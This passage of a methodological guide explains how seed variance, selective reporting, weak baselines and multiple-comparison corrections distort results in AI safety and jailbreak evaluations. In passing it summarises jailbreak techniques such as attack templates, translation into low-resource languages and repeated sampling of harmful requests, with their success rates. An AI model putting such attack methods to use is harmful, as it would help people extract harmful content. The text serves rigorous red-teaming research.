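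They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two general instruction datasets with all safety-related questions removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after every pass. They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, again with five seeds, for a total of 150 checkpoints. Every checkpoint answered 440 harmful requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and a judge model calculated the harmfulness score, which is the share of requests fulfilled.

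After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Some of that gap comes from sampling answers at temperature 0.7, but with 440 prompts the standard error from sampling is at most 2 points, so sampling alone would typically spread five runs over less than 5 points. The 9-point gap is also the largest that Fraser and colleagues found among many configurations, so it probably overstates the usual effect of a seed.

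The main finding of Fraser and colleagues held for every seed: fine-tuning on the two datasets raised harmfulness substantially for both models, and training on a model's own answers raised it far less, which suggests that the new content causes most of the increase. Smaller effects were less certain. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over seeds overlapped so much that a team with one seed might have concluded the opposite. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single checkpoint five times, the scores also varied more after fine-tuning than before, so a team that estimates noise on the untouched baseline will probably underestimate it in the defended arm.

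### How often a model fails, and on which prompts

Two models can both fail on 30% of prompts, but on different ones. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that randomness in training has different effects on how often a model fails and on which prompts it fails.

Chang and colleagues started from a public collection of one-billion-parameter models, whose developers had pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, changing only the seed. They gave each of these 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, with seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. Each of the resulting 150 models then gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in an attack. A judge model recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. For every pair of models, they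 calculated the correlation between the two lists of rates and corrected it for the noise from sampling only 20 answers per prompt.

| What two models share | Correlation across prompts | A prompt that nearly always breaks one nearly always breaks the other | A lead of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, in separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
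| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run on the same data changes which prompts break a model almost as much as new data does. New data had the larger effect for all 25 datasets. Separate pretraining runs also differed in which prompts broke them at 150 and 300 million parameters. These differences are large enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Chang and colleagues matched models across two post-training seeds by failure rates alone and found the right pretraining run for all 75.

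How often a model fails depends much more on the data. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough (the interval for the data runs from 12% to 70%), but the post-training seed's effect is clearly not negligible here, even though the seed barely affects which prompts succeed. It seems to make a model somewhat more or less likely to refuse prompts in general.

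Post-training seeds matter a good deal for a claim that a defence lowers the failure rate, but they can give false reassurance about a claim that one attack is the strongest. The best of 91 attack templates on one model stayed the best in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so the best template would often change even without retraining. This is presumably why the figure for post-training seeds was only 67%, even though those models were nearly alike. Larger leads are more reliable, but leads of more than 20 points still reversed in 8.9% of comparisons between pretraining runs.

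Jailbreaks can still transfer between models. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another pretraining run on the same data, where they worked only about 7% less often. That drop would matter little to an attacker, but a researcher who ranks attacks using one model might still publish the wrong order.

Average failure rates also vary between models pretrained on the same data. A single model's average typically differed by 3.44 points from the average for its pretraining dataset, nearly as much as the 3.5-point standard deviation across the 25 dataset averages. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the full set of models 23.4% of the time. Using three base models per dataset reduced the typical error from 3.44 to 1.99 points.

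Recording the seed doesn't replace repeating the run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware. Models built on these repeats correlated at 0.844 with one another and with those built on the original, compared with 0.814 for models built on different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Small differences in the order in which a graphics chip does its arithmetic apparently grow over a long run until the models differ about as much as models trained from different seeds. By the same logic, a team can't expect much extra precision from using the same training seed in both arms of a comparison, although the study didn't test this for post-training.

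All 150 models come from one small family, and larger models may behave differently. Checking would be costly, as each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours when another team pretrained a set of models with seven billion parameters. The judge also missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, where an audit of its labels suggests about 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models by hand, and models with a shared base still agreed more closely than models without one. That makes it unlikely that the judge created the pattern, though the interval for the size of the difference is wide. (Disagreement between judges is a source of error in its own right, and a later section takes it up.)

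### Seeds on one model only

Few teams can repeat every training run. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, developed a defence that trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. They compared it with an earlier method, MAGIC, on three open models, and ran three training seeds of each method on one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the measures show how much this adds:

| Measure on Qwen2.5-7B | MAGIC, by seed | DACE, by seed | Difference between means |
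|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on adversarial prompts | 19.8%, 21.2%, 18.1% | 6.8%, 6.2%, 7.6% | 12.8 points |
| Harmless requests answered | 94.5%, 93.6%, 94.4% | 94.0%, 94.4%, 94.0% | 0.03 points |

The difference in attack success is more than eight times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations across seeds, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference on harmless requests to seed noise, and claim only that their defence does not reduce the model's willingness to answer. The results across seeds support that claim, because they limit any difference on these prompts to about a point in either direction. Authors seldom point out which of their own results are noise, and doing so makes their larger claims easier to believe.

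The other two models have no repeated runs, and the main tables show one representative run per row. Yu and colleagues report that their method, DACE, beats MAGIC in 23 of 27 comparisons on harmful prompts. In one of these wins, on Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rates were 7.5% for DACE and 7.6% for MAGIC. On the same test, the smaller model with repeated runs had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.7 points for DACE and 1.6 for MAGIC. If the spread is similar on the larger model, this comparison is a tie. Yu and colleagues state that the seeds cover only one model, but a reader who sees only the count of 23 can't tell which wins exceed the variation between seeds.

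### How many seeds, and where to put them

A few runs give a decent average but a poor estimate of the spread between runs, and the team needs both to calculate an interval. If the runs happen to have a standard deviation of 3 points, the error from training alone is:

| Training runs | Standard error of the mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 points | ± 27 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points | ± 7.5 points |
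| 5 | 1.3 points | ± 3.7 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | ± 2.1 points |

The intervals are wider than 1.96 standard errors because the team is also estimating the spread. Three runs are enough to confirm a 13-point effect like the one in DACE. For an effect of 5 points, five runs is a sensible minimum. Two runs of one model are almost useless by themselves, but two runs of each of six models provide six estimates of the spread, and the team can pool them if the spread seems similar across models. (A mixed-effects model, which a later section covers, does this more formally.)

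Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider the trade-off between running five models once each and running one model five times. The choice should depend on the claim. For a claim about models in general, if the spread between runs is 3 points, a second run of all six models in the invented grid would reduce the standard error only from 3.2 to 3.1 points. Using the same number of training runs on six new models would reduce it to the 2.3 points calculated earlier. For a claim about a named model, runs of other models can't replace further runs of that one.

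When a team can't repeat every cell, some rules follow:

- Train each copy once and test it on every language and prompt set. Testing is usually cheap compared with training. But the 40 combinations of language and prompt set that a copy answers all share its luck, so they count as one training run.
- For a claim about a released model, spend nothing on training seeds. Spend the money on prompts, then on repeated answers.
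- For a claim about pretraining data, repeat pretraining before post-training. If the 32% and 19% shares carry over to the 3.44-point error, three post-training seeds on one base model would cut it to about 3.0 points, whereas three base models cut it to 1.99.
- Choose the cells to repeat before seeing any results, starting with the comparison in the headline. A team that reruns only disappointing cells will push its averages upward.
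- Don't repeat only the cheapest model or dataset. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the commercial model GPT-4o-mini, they repeated runs only on the dataset that cost $17.42 a run, because the other cost $37.95. That is understandable, but with their open models the variation differed between datasets.
- Apply the measured spread to the cells with a single run, and say that this is an assumption. With a spread of 3 points, a difference of less than about 8 points between two trained models with one run each is unresolved, however many prompts they answered. If only one arm involves training, the limit is about 6 points, so in the invented grid the 3-point improvement for model E is unresolved, while the 8-point deterioration for model F probably is not luck.

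## What goes wrong when selected cells are reported

The intervals and tests so far assume that the team chose its comparison before seeing the result. If the team instead reports the best of all 240 comparisons, the 95% interval for that comparison will miss the true value far more than 5% of the time, even if every number in the grid is correct.

Researchers can select results by putting their best cell in the abstract, reporting only the datasets or models on which their method did well, comparing it with a weak baseline, or leaving out disappointing runs. They can also count an attack as successful if it works under any of several conditions. None of this requires dishonesty, because a disappointing run often looks like a bug.

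### The largest of 240 noisy gains

Suppose the defence does nothing, so the true difference in every comparison is zero. With a 30% failure rate and 200 prompts per arm, each comparison has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the 240 comparisons are independent, the largest apparent gain averages about 2.8 standard errors, or 13 points. The ordinary 95% interval around a gain of that size runs from 4 to 22 points, so the defence would seem to work.

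Selection also exaggerates real effects. If the defence cut the true failure rate by 6 points in every comparison, the largest observed cut would be about 19 points. The 34-point drop in the invented abstract is about seven standard errors, far too large for chance alone. The defence therefore almost certainly helps in that comparison, but probably by less than 34 points.

The comparisons in a real grid share some of their luck. In the simplest case, every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a part common to all the comparisons and a part of its own. The common part can make the whole grid look good or bad, but it can't lift one comparison above the others. Only the separate parts can, and their standard deviation is √(1−ρ) standard errors, so the average maximum shrinks by the same factor:

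| Comparisons searched | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 points | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 40 | 9.9 points | 7.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 240 | 12.9 points | 9.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 14.9 points | 10.5 points | 4.7 points |

A small grid offers little protection, since searching ten comparisons already produces more than half the inflation of searching 240.

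The table also makes correlation look more helpful than it usually is, because correlation in practice tends to come in blocks. Suppose the eight languages for one model and prompt set have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and everything else is independent. The best comparison still averages a little over 12 points, because the team has 30 independent blocks to search. If training runs also differ by 3 points through luck, all 40 comparisons for one model move together, but this variation adds to the existing noise, so the expected maximum rises to between 14 and 15 points.

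Larger samples reduce the inflation. With only 50 prompts per arm, the best of 240 independent comparisons would average 26 points. Selecting among averages inflates results much less than selecting among single comparisons. If the team highlights the best of its eight languages, each averaged over 30 independent comparisons, the expected inflation is only about 1.2 points.

### How much selection inflates published scores

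Public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared test, select in the same way. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 benchmarks. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average. This somewhat overstates the error for a full benchmark, because ranking models on only half the tasks is noisier.

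Xu and colleagues estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, is 0.9 points too high. This overestimate is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the test's record score in 2025.

They also offer a correction that needs no new data. The correction repeatedly draws a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranks the models again, and measures how far the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on the full set. It then scales down the average excess to account for the full test's larger size. In the split-half experiment, this reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

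Developers can also select before they submit anything. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They also entered two identical copies of one model to measure how much a second try can help. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise, but a developer who could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places.

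A safety team does something similar when it trains a defended model five times and reports the best copy. If the copies' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five will be about 3.5 points below the average, and another lab following the same recipe should expect the average rate.

### How many hidden tries a result can survive

Readers usually don't know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive.

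Their formula assumes the worst case for a false claim, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival model. It divides each variant's apparent lead into luck that all the variants share and luck of its own. Once the shared luck is fixed, the variants are independent, so the probability that all k stay below a given lead is the probability that one does, raised to the power k. Subtracting this from one gives the probability that at least one variant exceeds the lead. The formula then averages that probability over all possible amounts of shared luck.

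The result depends on how strongly the hidden variants are correlated, which outsiders can't observe. Yang and Chen therefore plot a sensitivity curve. It shows the largest number of hidden variants for which the lead still passes a 5% test, given an assumed minimum correlation between variants. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the lead passes with up to 17 hidden variants, provided every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. In their illustrative scenarios, 27 correlated variants require as large a lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

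Estimating the inflation from selection requires the correlation between headline scores. In a family of five fine-tuned copies of one small model, the copies' results on individual questions had a correlation of about 0.9, but their headline scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The headline score was the average of two tests, and the smaller test, with under a tenth of the questions, supplied 91% of the noise in that average. The correlation between headline scores rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger test as the sampling unit. A team that uses a correlation from answers to single prompts could badly misjudge the inflation in its own grid.

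Yang and Chen then audited 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one developer's model beats the model ranked just below it. They found that 391 of the claims lacked statistical support, even before allowing for hidden selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbouring scores are bound to be close with almost 400 models on one board, so this is no evidence against large gaps between models. Some of the 391 leads may still be real.

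Hidden selection matters for the other three claims. When Yang and Chen assumed 27 variants with a minimum correlation of 0.56, their formula supported none of these claims. In one case this was only because the formula's assumptions broke down, and a cruder correction still supported the claim. The top-ranked model's lead would hold up with 27 variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for error in the formula's other inputs. Nobody outside the developer knows whether the correlations are that high. The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and no one has shown that any developer tried that many variants for this leaderboard.

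### Favourable datasets and models

Retesting on fresh data reveals when a cell's good result was luck, because the luck doesn't repeat. But if the reported datasets are ones on which the method really does perform better than on others, it will score just as well when retested on them, and the favourable selection will go undetected.

Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's rank. They ran 13 forecasting methods, from simple statistical rules to neural networks, on 13 standard datasets and ranked them by error. For each method, they then looked for the selection of datasets that gave it the best rank. With four datasets, a typical number in this field, 46% of the methods (6 of 13) could be presented as the best and 77% as among the top three.

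| Datasets chosen | Methods that could be "best" | Methods that could be "top three" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

With six datasets, 77% of the methods could still be presented as among the top three. One neural network, TCN, could rank first on six well-chosen datasets, although its rank on single datasets ran from first to last. Roque and colleagues show how much selection could change a method's rank, but they do not estimate how often researchers select datasets this way. They also count choosing a few unrepresentative datasets at random as cherry-picking. But a reader who sees four datasets and no reason for choosing them can't rule out cherry-picking.

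*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) points out that having more datasets available makes the problem worse if researchers still report only a few. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and 91,390 ways to choose four from 40.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) shows how selected results can mislead, using a deliberately useless method. The method discards the first quarter of every series of measurements and classifies the rest in the standard way. It had a lower error than the standard method on all 20 datasets selected from the paper's public archive. Across the full 85, it lowered the error by at least one percentage point on only 19, and on one dataset its error was 23 points higher.

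Researchers who test on only part of the archive often cite a lack of space. Dau and colleagues reject this excuse because one scatter plot can show any number of datasets. They accept a subset when researchers explain the choice, as one group did when it tested only small datasets because its algorithm was slow.

The team has the same freedom in choosing models, and because a grid has so few of them, leaving one out can change the conclusion. Without model F, which the defence harmed, the mean gain in the invented grid rises from 6 points to 8.8, and the 95% interval for models in general, now a gain of 4 to 14 points, no longer includes a loss. The team could easily find a reason to drop F after seeing the results, such as an unusual filter used by its provider. Even if the reason is good, readers need to see the results with and without F.

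### Weak baselines

A method can also look good because it was compared with a weak baseline. Suppose that, in the invented example, adding a one-line instruction to refuse harmful requests would have cut the baseline's failure rate from 30% to 25%. The defence's 24% would then be 1 point better than this obvious, simple alternative, while the abstract reports a 6-point improvement.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes two reviews that found this problem in other fields. Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning had improved language models' reasoning, and found that the papers reported much lower scores for the original models than earlier reports had. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers in which machine learning seemed to solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60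 of them, the researchers had understated how well the standard methods perform.

In attack studies, the baseline is often weak because it gets fewer tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods that allowed each method about 50 tries per request but gave the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests had succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave them 50 tries each at a high randomness setting, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, and some of the requests were hardly harmful, which probably raised all the rates. Still, most of the methods apparently did worse than repeating the unmodified request.

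### Success under any of several conditions

Some rates have selection built into their definition. Suppose a defended model fails on 24% of requests in each of eight languages, and the team counts a request as a failure if the model fulfils it in any of them. If the model fails on the same requests in every language, the combined rate is still 24%. If failures are independent between languages, it is 1 − 0.76⁸, or 89%. Readers can't work out the combined rate from the single-language rates alone.

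*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports a headline success rate of 79% for requests translated into languages with little training data. That figure counts a request as a success if it worked in any of four languages. The best single language, Zulu, reached 53%, and Scots Gaelic reached 43%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one reported Scots Gaelic success and got three answers that were no use to an attacker, though one example isn't enough to estimate the correct overall rate. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, later found single translated requests ineffective against several commercial models.

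A combined rate is the right quantity to estimate for an attacker who will try every language, and Yong and colleagues define it that way in the body of their paper. They apply the same rule to a group of widely used languages, which reached 11%, so their contrast between the two groups doesn't depend on the extra attempts. But comparing the combined rate of 79% with the rate of under 1% for untranslated English mixes the effect of the languages with the effect of having four attempts.

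Combined rates can be much higher than single rates. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreak methods on three models and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they would be to an attacker. The strongest single method averaged 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. Taking the best method for each request gave 0.95 to 0.99.

Combining conditions also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as unsafe, and its errors are independent, 37 tries will produce at least one false success on 31% of requests. A paper that reports a combined rate should therefore give the rate for each condition and the number of tries beside it.

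### When it is legitimate to pick a cell

Researchers who only want to show that a failure exists may search as widely as they like. The trouble starts when they attach a size to what they found, as in "the defence cuts failures by up to 34 points". A team that wants to make such a claim can do it in five steps:

1. Divide the prompts in half at random before looking at any results. Keep all translations and variants of a prompt in the same half, because otherwise the two halves share some of their luck.
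2. Choose the best comparison using the first half only.
3. Report that comparison's result on the second half, with its interval, whatever it turns out to be.
4. If the defence involves training, repeat the chosen comparison with a new training seed. Both halves came from the same trained copy, so splitting the prompts cannot remove luck in training. If there was no training, use a new sampling seed.
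5. State how many comparisons the search covered, including any in pilot runs.

In the invented grid, each half has 100 prompts per arm, and the standard error of a comparison rises to 6.5 points. If the defence does nothing and the comparisons are independent, the comparison with the largest gain on the first half will show an average gain of 18 points there and zero on the second half. The drawback is a wide interval, about 13 points either side of the estimate.

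When more prompts are available, it is better to select on the whole grid and then test the winner on new ones. A thousand new prompts for each arm would take 2,000 answers, about 2% of what the grid has already used, and would reduce the standard error to 2 points. (Corrections for many tests, which a later section covers, limit false findings but do not by themselves remove the exaggeration from the winning estimate.)

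The result of a single split also depends on which prompts landed in which half. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a protocol for researchers who search for the best prompt or program for a model. They first freeze a shortlist, then split fresh test data in two, using one part to weight the candidates by score and the other to evaluate them. They repeat the split many times and average the results. Different splits can favour different candidates, so the average describes how well the selection procedure works. A claim about one named cell still needs new data from that cell.

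For the invented grid, an honest version of the "up to" sentence might read: "The largest of the 240 gains was 39 points on the prompts used to select it and 29 points (95% interval 16 to 42) on the remaining prompts, compared with a mean gain of 6 points over the whole grid."

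## Testing hundreds of cells without counting chance results as findings

Splitting the prompts protects a team that wants to report one comparison, but teams often want to report many, such as all the languages in which the defence helps. If the defence does nothing, each of the 240 comparisons has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. The team should expect 12 "significant" results, with the defence seeming to help in six and do harm in the other six.

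### Two error rates

A family of tests is the set of comparisons over which a team controls an error rate. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the family. If a team runs 240 independent tests at the 5% significance level on a defence that has no effect, this probability is 1 − 0.95²⁴⁰, or more than 99.999%.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all results declared findings. A team that holds this rate at 5% and declares 20 findings should expect about one of them to be false. When no effect is real, every finding is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false finding. The two rates differ once some effects are real, because a long list of findings can then include a few false ones and still have a low false discovery rate.

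### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg on the grid

**Bonferroni** divides the 5% equally among the tests, so each of the 240 comparisons needs p below 0.05/240, or 0.00021. That takes a difference of 3.7 standard errors, or about 17 points, compared with 9 points for a single test. The chance of any false positive stays at or below 5% however the comparisons are correlated, because the 240 individual chances add up to at most 0.05.

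**Holm** starts in the same place and then relaxes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/240. If it is larger, stop and declare nothing.
3. Otherwise declare a finding and compare the next with 0.05/239, then 0.05/238, and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure.

The threshold can rise because each finding leaves one fewer comparison in which the defence might do nothing. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never yields fewer findings, but in a large grid it seldom yields many more. After 20 findings the threshold is still only 0.00023. Software usually reports Holm-adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Timesynth* (2026), a study of simulated health signals, describes calculating them by multiplying the kth smallest of m p-values by m − k + 1, raising any adjusted value that falls below the previous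 one to match it, and capping the result at 1.

**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate. The team sorts the p-values, finds the largest j for which the jth smallest is at most 0.05 × j/240, and declares the first j comparisons findings. It can declare 20 if the twentieth smallest p-value is below 0.0042, which corresponds to a difference of about 13 points. With a useless defence, about one of 240 p-values would fall below 0.0042 by chance, so if 20 do, roughly one of those 20 is luck.

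That guarantee holds when tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version holds under any correlation because it further divides the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/240, which is about 6.

Suppose the defence truly cuts failures by 15 points in 40 of the comparisons and does nothing in the other 200. With independent comparisons and a standard error of 4.6 points, the team should expect roughly these results:

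| Correction | Real effects found, of 40 | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 10 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 28 | 1.2 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 18 | 0.1 |
| Holm | 13 | 0.04 |
| Bonferroni | 13 | 0.04 |

Bonferroni and Holm almost eliminate false findings here, but they miss two-thirds of the real effects, and 15 points is a large effect.

### When comparisons share their luck

All eight languages use translations of the same prompts, so an unusual draw of prompts shifts all eight results at once. Sharing a baseline also makes results shift together. If a team tests two defences against one baseline arm, and that arm happens to fail unusually often, both defences look better than they are. When all three arms are equally noisy, half the variance of each difference from the baseline comes from the baseline itself, so the two differences have a correlation of 0.5.

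Correlation between tests doesn't change the expected number of false results, which is still 12, but it makes them cluster. If results were perfectly correlated across the eight languages, the grid would contain only 30 independent tests. The standard deviation of the number of false results would rise from 3.4 to 9.6, and the chance of having none would rise from almost zero to 21%. A Bonferroni correction for all 240 cells would still be valid but stricter than necessary, since a p-value threshold of 0.05/30, which corresponds to a difference of about 14 points, would be enough.

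Real correlations are weaker than that and nobody knows them in advance, so resampling methods take them from the data. Westfall and Young's method could work like this on the invented grid:

1. Toss a coin for each prompt. On heads, swap the labels "baseline" and "defended" on its answers, for every model and language at once.
2. Recalculate all 240 differences, divide each by its standard error, and record the largest.
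3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. For each real comparison, take the share of rounds in which the recorded maximum was at least as large. This share is the adjusted p-value.

If the defence does nothing, the labels are arbitrary, so the shuffled grids show how large the biggest difference tends to be by chance. The same coin flip applies to all translations of a prompt, which preserves their correlation. Step-down versions, such as Romano and Wolf's, then set aside the comparisons already found significant and repeat the calculation for the rest, as Holm's method does.

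*Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) describes a related method for comparing several systems with one another. It shuffles each question's scores among the systems and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. In simulations of search engines with no true differences, this was the only correction whose error rate matched the intended 5%. The others were too strict. The paper nevertheless recommends Benjamini–Hochberg, combined with the rank-based Wilcoxon test, because it detects more real differences. That is reasonable if a few false findings are tolerable, but the simulation can't show that Benjamini–Hochberg limits family-wise error in general. All the simulated systems were equal, which is the one case where the family-wise error rate equals the false discovery rate that Benjamini–Hochberg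 controls.

Correcting for multiple tests can't fix p-values that leave out a source of noise. Suppose the defence recipe has no effect on average, but random variation in training moves each copy's failure rate by 3 points. The true standard error is then 5.5 points, and shuffling prompts doesn't account for the added noise. A team that calculates its p-values with a standard error of 4.6 points should expect 24 false results instead of 12, and about 0.5 instead of 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction.

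### How much the choice of correction matters

Arawjo compared eleven treatments of p-values in simulations for the evalstats package, testing every pair among 3 to 20 conditions. These are some of the results for yes-or-no scores, averaged over sample sizes from 15 to 1,000:

| Correction | Family-wise error | Chance of separating the best condition from all others |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
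| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

The error rates come from simulations with no real differences, so the low figure for Benjamini–Hochberg has the same limitation as before. Among the methods that control family-wise error, the best beats Bonferroni by only about two percentage points. A team with too little data will gain far more from adding prompts than from using a more sophisticated correction.

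Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for samples of 30 or more. Westfall–Young was much slower, and its error rate reached 6.9% with 50 items. For samples below 30, or when any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, Arawjo recommends using Shaffer's method for the whole family. Safety grids will often meet the second condition, since a cell with a 1% failure rate has about two failures in 200 prompts.

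Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using logical links between hypotheses. If models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining hypotheses of equality can be true, and the next threshold is 0.05 instead of 0.05/2. The 240 comparisons of defence with baseline have no such links, so Shaffer's method gives them the same thresholds as Holm's.

Intervals also need correcting if readers will scan them for ones that exclude zero. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which is almost identical to Bonferroni. It would widen each interval in the grid from ±9 points to ±17.

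*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false finding in 19% of simulations. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. The uncorrected rate would have been 26% if the six tests were independent, but they are correlated because the pairs share models and questions.

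Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models of similar accuracy on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three differences was no longer significant when Mandujano Reyes replaced the paired tests with a mixed-effects model, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Both analyses are defensible, so a paper shouldn't use that difference to rank the two models.

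Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with an omnibus test, a single test of whether all the models are equal. Its error rate in the simulation was 5.2%. But one very bad model is enough to make the result significant, even if the other models are all equal, so the pairwise tests still need their own correction, which Mandujano Reyes also recommends.

### Choosing the family

All these procedures take the family as given, and choosing it is mostly a matter of judgement. In the invented grid, the team could defend several choices:

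| Family | Tests | Bonferroni threshold | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison named in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 9.0 points |
| Eight languages for one model and prompt set | 8 | 0.0063 | 12.5 points |
| All comparisons for one model | 40 | 0.0013 | 14.8 points |
| The whole grid | 240 | 0.00021 | 17.0 points |
| The grid and an equal one of harmless requests | 480 | 0.00010 | 17.8 points |

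Authors gain little from using a small family of tests. Going from 40 tests to 240 raises the difference needed for significance by about 2 points, which a third more prompts would offset. But splitting the 240 tests into six families of 40, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, leaves a 26% chance of at least one in the paper.

A workable rule is to include in the family every comparison that could have produced the claim in the paper. The claim "The defence helps model A in Zulu on the first prompt set" has a family of one if the team preregistered that prediction, but a family of 240 if the team found the result by looking through the grid.

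Authors can shrink the family in their own favor by splitting one table into several, counting only the comparisons they print, or calling a disappointing outcome exploratory once they have seen it. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, they can also benefit from enlarging the family with comparisons that are certain to be significant. If 100 of the 240 comparisons are of this kind, the next-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.021. Benjamini–Hochberg also limits the expected share of false findings only across the whole list. If a paper highlights three surprising findings from that list, far more than 5% of such highlights may be false.

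There are also honest ways to keep the family of tests small. One is to fix a single primary contrast in the plan, and Krishnamachari recommends doing the same for metrics. The team can also average over cells before testing, or leave out comparisons that nobody needs. Arawjo gives the example of 8 models and 5 prompts, which make 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs. The invented grid has 480 cells and almost 115,000 possible pairs, and nearly all of those comparisons are pointless, such as model A in Hindi against model D in Zulu.

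Two recent papers are open about their choice of family. *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of AI agents that operate computers, applies Holm within each block of experiments and again over all 12 tests in the paper, and labels any result that passes only the within-block correction. It also works out beforehand which tests could pass. One could not pass the paper-wide correction whatever the new results were, which is useful to know before paying for the experiments. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), a study of models that grade reasoning step by step, applies Holm separately to families of 14 comparisons, but names one family as the main one and labels others as secondary. It also discloses that the researchers designed one family's analysis late, while checking their results. Readers who prefer a wider family can't always recompute everything from such labels, but they can see which findings depend on the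 narrow one.

### Results that vanish under Holm

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models notice needs that a user has only implied. One of its three scores, Recovery, measures whether a model offers something useful after the user has signalled that the task is finished. The paper calculated all 36 correlations among these three scores and six standard benchmarks.

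| Correlations | Significant uncorrected | After Benjamini–Hochberg | After Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 33 | 33 | 26 |
| Recovery with the six benchmarks | 3 | 3 | 0 |

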